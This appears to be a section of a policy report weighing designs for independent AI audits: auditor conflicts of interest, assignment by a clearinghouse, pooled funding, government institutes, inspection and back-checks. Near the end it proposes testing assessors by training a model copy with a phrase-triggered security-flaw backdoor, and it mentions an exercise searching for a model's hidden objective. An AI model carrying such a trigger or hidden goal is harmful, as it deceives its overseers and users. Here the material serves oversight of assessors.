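Competition makes private verifiers faster, but they may compete to please developers. Evidence from credit ratings is mixed on whether competition lowers standards, and it gives no reason to expect competition to raise them when the assessed party chooses the assessor. Supporters of licensing reply that the government can withdraw a lax verifier's licence. That works if officials can tell which verifiers are lax. They could compare how often each verifier's clients suffer everyday failures, such as data leaks.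 Catastrophes are rare and may happen only once, so to judge how well verifiers guard against them, officials would have to inspect the verifiers' work. That would take some of the experts whose scarcity was a reason to use private verifiers.

Governments would need fewer experts to check private verifiers' work than to do all the assessments themselves. Suppose six developers each need a team of 20 assessors. A government doing everything itself would have to employ 120 experts, but one that repeated a fifth of the private verifiers' work would need about 24. This is a good argument for private verifiers backed by a competent public inspector, but it gives little support to a system that licenses verifiers and then leaves them alone.

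Supporters also argue that a market for AI assessment has to start somewhere. At a hearing on AB 1405 summarised by Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses depend on and called the bill "a good first step". The California Chamber of Commerce replied that it was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, and that a register without such standards would create distrust. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, supported the bill (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*), while the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed industry associations among the opponents.

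The Chamber was right about the missing standards. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so at first much will depend on each auditor's own methods. But people often develop standards by doing the work, so waiting for them could delay audits indefinitely. Underwriters Laboratories was testing electrical goods for fire insurers when electrical safety codes were still new. A crude early audit of an AI developer can still be useful, as long as the auditor publishes its methods and nobody treats the result as proof that the model is safe. California requires registered auditors to disclose a description of their procedures, apart from trade secrets, but lets their clients keep the audit reports private.

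## Designs for AI assessors, tested against the record

The AI audit laws and pledges of 2026 let developers choose their own assessors. Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed five broad designs for AI assessment, some of which would take that choice away. Older industries have tried parts of each, so there is some evidence on how the designs would work.

### Professional rules for auditors whom developers hire

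Brundage and colleagues propose that private firms and non-profits audit AI developers under rules similar to those for company auditors. Each report would state one of four assurance levels, so readers would know how much the auditor saw and what it could have missed.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly from outside, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
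| 2 | Months | Internal records, samples of logs, staff, models without their safeguards | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

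In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at level 1 and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

The main advantage of stating a level is that readers are less likely to mistake a narrow verdict for a broad one. The certificate for PIP's breast implants covered the company's procedures, and patients could not tell that nobody had tested the implants. The same confusion could easily arise with AI developers, because each runs many models. An auditor might correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is well protected while nobody examines a riskier model the company uses internally.

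Brundage and colleagues also want public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on consulting for audit clients, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Shareholdings are harder to deal with because many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, often because they used to work there, and shares in a private company are difficult to sell quickly. Excluding all these people could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the audited company, and have everyone else disclose theirs. They admit that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work.

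The small number of clients causes a similar difficulty. Other professions treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client supplies more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor paid equally by the six companies in the White House accord, and by no one else, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

The weakest point of the design is that the developer still chooses the auditor, as companies did before and after Enron. Brundage and colleagues recognize this and call for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. At level 3, one of the levels that offer the most assurance, they depart from the usual model and require someone other than the developer to pay.

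### What AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, a disclosure standard for evaluators, in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues say it covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and publication, and potential conflicts of interest. The standard also forbids tying an evaluator's pay to its findings.

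Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the checklist's clauses and finds several loopholes. The checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently did or have an offer to do so. One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during METR's assessment of the company, but METR could still answer "No" to that question. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, but no specific question on the checklist would have prompted a less open evaluator to mention the talks. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

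AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose a stake held by a competitor of the company it evaluates, but does not expressly forbid that competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would assess OpenAI from the inside. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

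Asking a few more questions would fill most of these gaps. But disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and in the experiments on conflicted advisers, disclosure sometimes made the advice worse.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks for stronger terms. They want evaluators inside a developer to have the same access as its senior staff and no other significant business with it. Developers could redact findings only temporarily and for specific reasons. The signatories also want evaluators to be confident that their funding will continue after an unflattering report. A developer can grant most of this by contract, but a promise of continued funding is more credible if the money comes from elsewhere.

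### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opt in would fund the system through fees, but an auditor could not win more work by pleasing them.

This proposal has the best experimental support, because the Gujarat trial combined random assignment with central payment and found that reports were much more truthful. But the trial also included back-checks, which the main outline of the clearinghouse does not mention.

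If the fee is voluntary, a developer can still punish a harsh report by leaving the scheme. Suppose ten accredited auditors share the work equally, and a developer that pays $2 million a year leaves for five years. An auditor hired directly by the developer would have lost $10 million. Under the clearinghouse, each auditor loses about $1 million, which is a much weaker reason to be lenient. But the clearinghouse loses the full $10 million, so it has a reason to keep developers happy, perhaps by accrediting undemanding auditors. A careless developer might also never join. Compulsory fees would solve both problems, but would require a law.

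Politicians could put pressure on the clearinghouse too. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. It concludes that agencies should oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and an administration that wanted lenient audits could try to influence which firms it accredits.

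### Pooled funds and donors

Developers could set up a similar fund without waiting for a law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different developer after a set period.

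That would be enough money. If six companies each paid $10 million a year, the fund would have $60 million, twice the cost of six audits at $5 million each. But the contributions would be voluntary, so companies could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, provide the first money and bring in the founding members, which would give the industry a good deal of influence over the fund's early rules.

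Donations avoid that dependence, and METR's record shows that a donor-funded evaluator can publish unwelcome findings. But a few donors could come to support most of the field. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes evaluators, industry and charities linked to effective altruism as closely intertwined, with the same people moving between them. Brundage's institute, AVERI, which campaigns for independent audits, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, The Decoder reports. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. That may well be true, but employees of AI companies often own shares in their employers.

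These ties make agreement between two evaluators less informative if the same foundation supports both, though the ties do not show that any particular finding is wrong. The post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder and that AI companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards.

### An inspectorate and protected outside researchers

None of these ways of funding an assessor shows whether it did the work well. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects company auditors. It would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They suggest it might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

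The evidence from company auditing gives this design reasonable support. But the PCAOB's inspectors mostly read auditors' files, and an inspector of AI audits who did the same could miss anything the developer had hidden from the auditor. A second assessment of the model itself would be more thorough.

Outsiders whom nobody has hired can also find what official assessors overlook. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of NIST, the US standards agency, which regularly tested commercial face recognition. NIST had no client to please, but for years it did not compare error rates between demographic groups, so it missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. *Gender Shades*, an audit by the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League, drew attention to such differences.

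Raji and colleagues compare audit systems in fields from finance to health care. They argue that an effective system must specify what auditors examine, how they stay independent, what access and legal protection they get, which standards they follow and what happens after the audit. Legal protection matters most to uninvited researchers, who risk losing their accounts or being sued if a developer's terms of use forbid their tests. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly.

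Access is the weak point, since most outsiders can test only what a developer has released. Companies can also use outsiders' methods in ways the outsiders never intended. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The accuracy claim did not address the legal complaints about how the company had collected its photographs.

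### Assessment by a government institute

A government institute doesn't depend on fees from the developer, and a law can give it access that the developer would refuse a private evaluator. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, describes draft European rules that would let the European Commission examine a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers it runs on. The Commission could also demand any level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

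Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and mistakes could harm people outside the company. Private auditors could handle security, governance and tests that don't need this access. In the nine industries they compared, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were greater and a few companies dominated the market. The comparison does not show that the audits worked.

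Staffing is one weak point. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees. Brundage and colleagues say the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and its American counterpart has substantially fewer resources. A lack of staff can leave reforms unfinished. Gujarat's pollution board adopted random assignment but, years later, had not begun the back-checks. One possible remedy is a federally funded research centre outside the civil service, which the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says could compete with industry for recruits.

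Political pressure is harder to remedy. A government may want its own country's developers to beat foreign rivals, and may buy the models it is judging. The head of a government institute may fear losing a job or a budget, much as a private auditor fears losing a client. An institute that publishes its methods gives outsiders some chance to notice if its standards fall. It could also use test questions that developers have not seen, as in a NIST programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

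### What assignment and inspection each change

Assignment mainly lowers the gain from a false verdict (g in the honesty condition, g < q × L), and inspection mainly raises the chance of exposure (q).

In the earlier example, the assessor had a client worth $10 million over five years and an expected loss from exposure of $5 million (5% of $100 million). Suppose a proper assessment costs $1.5 million a year. If the client can dismiss the assessor, signing whatever the client wants without doing the work is worth $10 million, which is more than the expected loss, so the assessor profits from dishonesty.

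If a clearinghouse assigns the assessor for five years at the same fee, the assessor gains nothing by flattering the client. But it can still save $7.5 million by inventing its results, more than the $5 million it would expect to lose. The Gujarat auditors had the same incentive, because the bonus for accuracy was smaller than the cost of an honest audit.

Now suppose that, at some point in the five years, inspectors redo the work for one client in five, and that they recognise a false verdict half the time. The chance of exposure becomes

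q = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 14.5%

The expected loss rises to $14.5 million, which is enough to deter the assessor whether or not the client can dismiss it. If the inspectors recognise only one false verdict in five, q is 8.8% and the expected loss is $8.8 million. That still deters an assigned assessor from skipping the work, but not one that the client can dismiss. Assignment therefore makes mediocre inspection good enough, which matters in a field with few experienced inspectors.

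### How back-checks could work for AI

The simplest back-check is a blind second assessment, in which another team tests an exact copy of the model without seeing the first team's verdict. The first team must not know in advance which of its assessments the second team will repeat, and the second team must not hope to get work from the developer.

Two honest teams testing the same AI system will often get different results. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input to an AI system can produce different outputs by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing each of 100 tasks. If two teams each run the test once, their scores will differ by more than about 14 percentage points one time in 20. With 1,000 tasks, that threshold drops to about 4 points.

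Inspectors can learn more from a series of back-checks than from one. An honest assessor should underestimate danger about as often as it overestimates it. The probability that it would report less danger than the second team in at least nine of ten back-checks by chance is about 1%. An assessor with such a record may be dishonest, sincerely biased or worse at finding faults than the second team, but in each case relying parties should trust it less.

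A second team can share the first team's blind spots, just as the rating agencies shared flawed data on house prices. The inspectors could address this by planting faults, because they would then know the right answer. They could have someone train a copy of a model to insert a security flaw whenever a request contains a certain phrase, and see whether the assessor notices. For an audit of a company's controls, they could add a fictitious unauthorised download to a copy of its access logs.

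Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when teams of researchers searched a model for a hidden objective that its trainers had given it. Such an exercise tests the searchers' skill but not their honesty, because they know there is something to find and no client will be annoyed if they find it. To test honesty as well, inspectors would have to use the altered model in an ordinary paid assessment, with the developer's cooperation but without the assessor's knowledge.

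An assessor that finds all ten planted faults could still plausibly miss a quarter of similar faults. Faults that arise naturally may also be harder to find than the ones people know how to plant. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a real model is safe, though a low score is good evidence that the assessor is unreliable.

### Staff, secrecy, cost and speed

The shortage of qualified assessors is the most serious practical objection. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Back-checks would need some of the same people. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills, and letting specialist groups work under a lead auditor. A government could also begin with the few largest developers and repeat only part of each assessment. Making audits compulsory before enough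 qualified staff were available would encourage superficial work.

Developers worry that more assessors mean more leaks. Open Philanthropy, a funder, expects evaluators to find it harder to get access as security requirements increase. Assessors can work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR staff do at Anthropic. Software can also let them run tests without seeing the model or revealing their questions. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Assessors also have legitimate reasons to keep some details out of their own reports. Canada's AI safety institute, in an article summarised by UK AISI, argues that evaluators should state their aims and methods clearly but withhold dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons. These concerns justify restricting who sees the evidence, but a second team under the same restrictions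 could still check it.

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. The lower end of Koivula and Tlaie's range for capital spending is $19 billion, and an audit at $5 million a year would be about 0.03% of that. The same audit could be prohibitively expensive for a start-up, which is a reason to match the assurance level to the risk.

Speed is harder, since a level 2 audit takes months and a developer may release several models in that time. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors could review slow-changing matters such as security and management once or twice a year, test each new model before release, and use software to monitor for changes in between. Each verdict would lapse when the conditions behind it no longer held. This would shorten the wait before a release, though unexpected results would still sometimes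 require a delay.

### Who writes the standards

Whoever writes the standards can weaken every other rule. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) has published its member companies' practices for outside assessment, which they would use "where appropriate". Developers know their systems best, but they benefit from a narrow view of what is appropriate. Evaluators wrote AEF-1, and they benefit from rules their own staff can meet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

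Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both industries substantial representation on the inspectorate's board, and let several governments appoint and remove members. This would make capture by one company or government harder, but it might also slow changes to the standards. Publishing the standards and the reasons for each exception would at least let outsiders object.

### The smallest set of rules the evidence supports

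Nobody has tested a full system of this kind on AI developers. In the table, "tested" means a trial or comparison in another industry supports the rule, "inferred" means documented cases suggest it, and "conjectural" means it rests mainly on reasoning.

| Rule | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body assigns each assessor and pays it a fixed fee from compulsory contributions | Tested, as part of a package | Pollution audits in Gujarat |
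| Independent checkers repeat a random sample of assessments | Tested, as part of the same package | Gujarat; inspections of company auditors give weaker support |
| The assessor sends its full findings directly to a regulator | Inferred | Employers in New York kept audits private; Vale reportedly replaced a consultant that would not certify its dam |
| The assessor decides what to examine and lists what the developer refused to show it | Inferred | PIP's certifier never tested the implants; clients in New York chose which data to share |
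| A regulator states in advance which findings would delay a release | Inferred | The dirtiest plants in Gujarat, which risked closure, made most of the cuts in pollution |
| Inspectors plant known faults to measure how many each assessor finds | Conjectural | Research exercises test skill but not honesty |

Registers of interests and cooling-off periods are not in the table because the evidence for them is weaker and assigning assessors to developers serves part of the same purpose. They become more important if developers continue to choose their assessors. In that case, back-checks are the first rule to adopt, since inspection appears to have improved some company audits even though clients still chose and paid their auditors.
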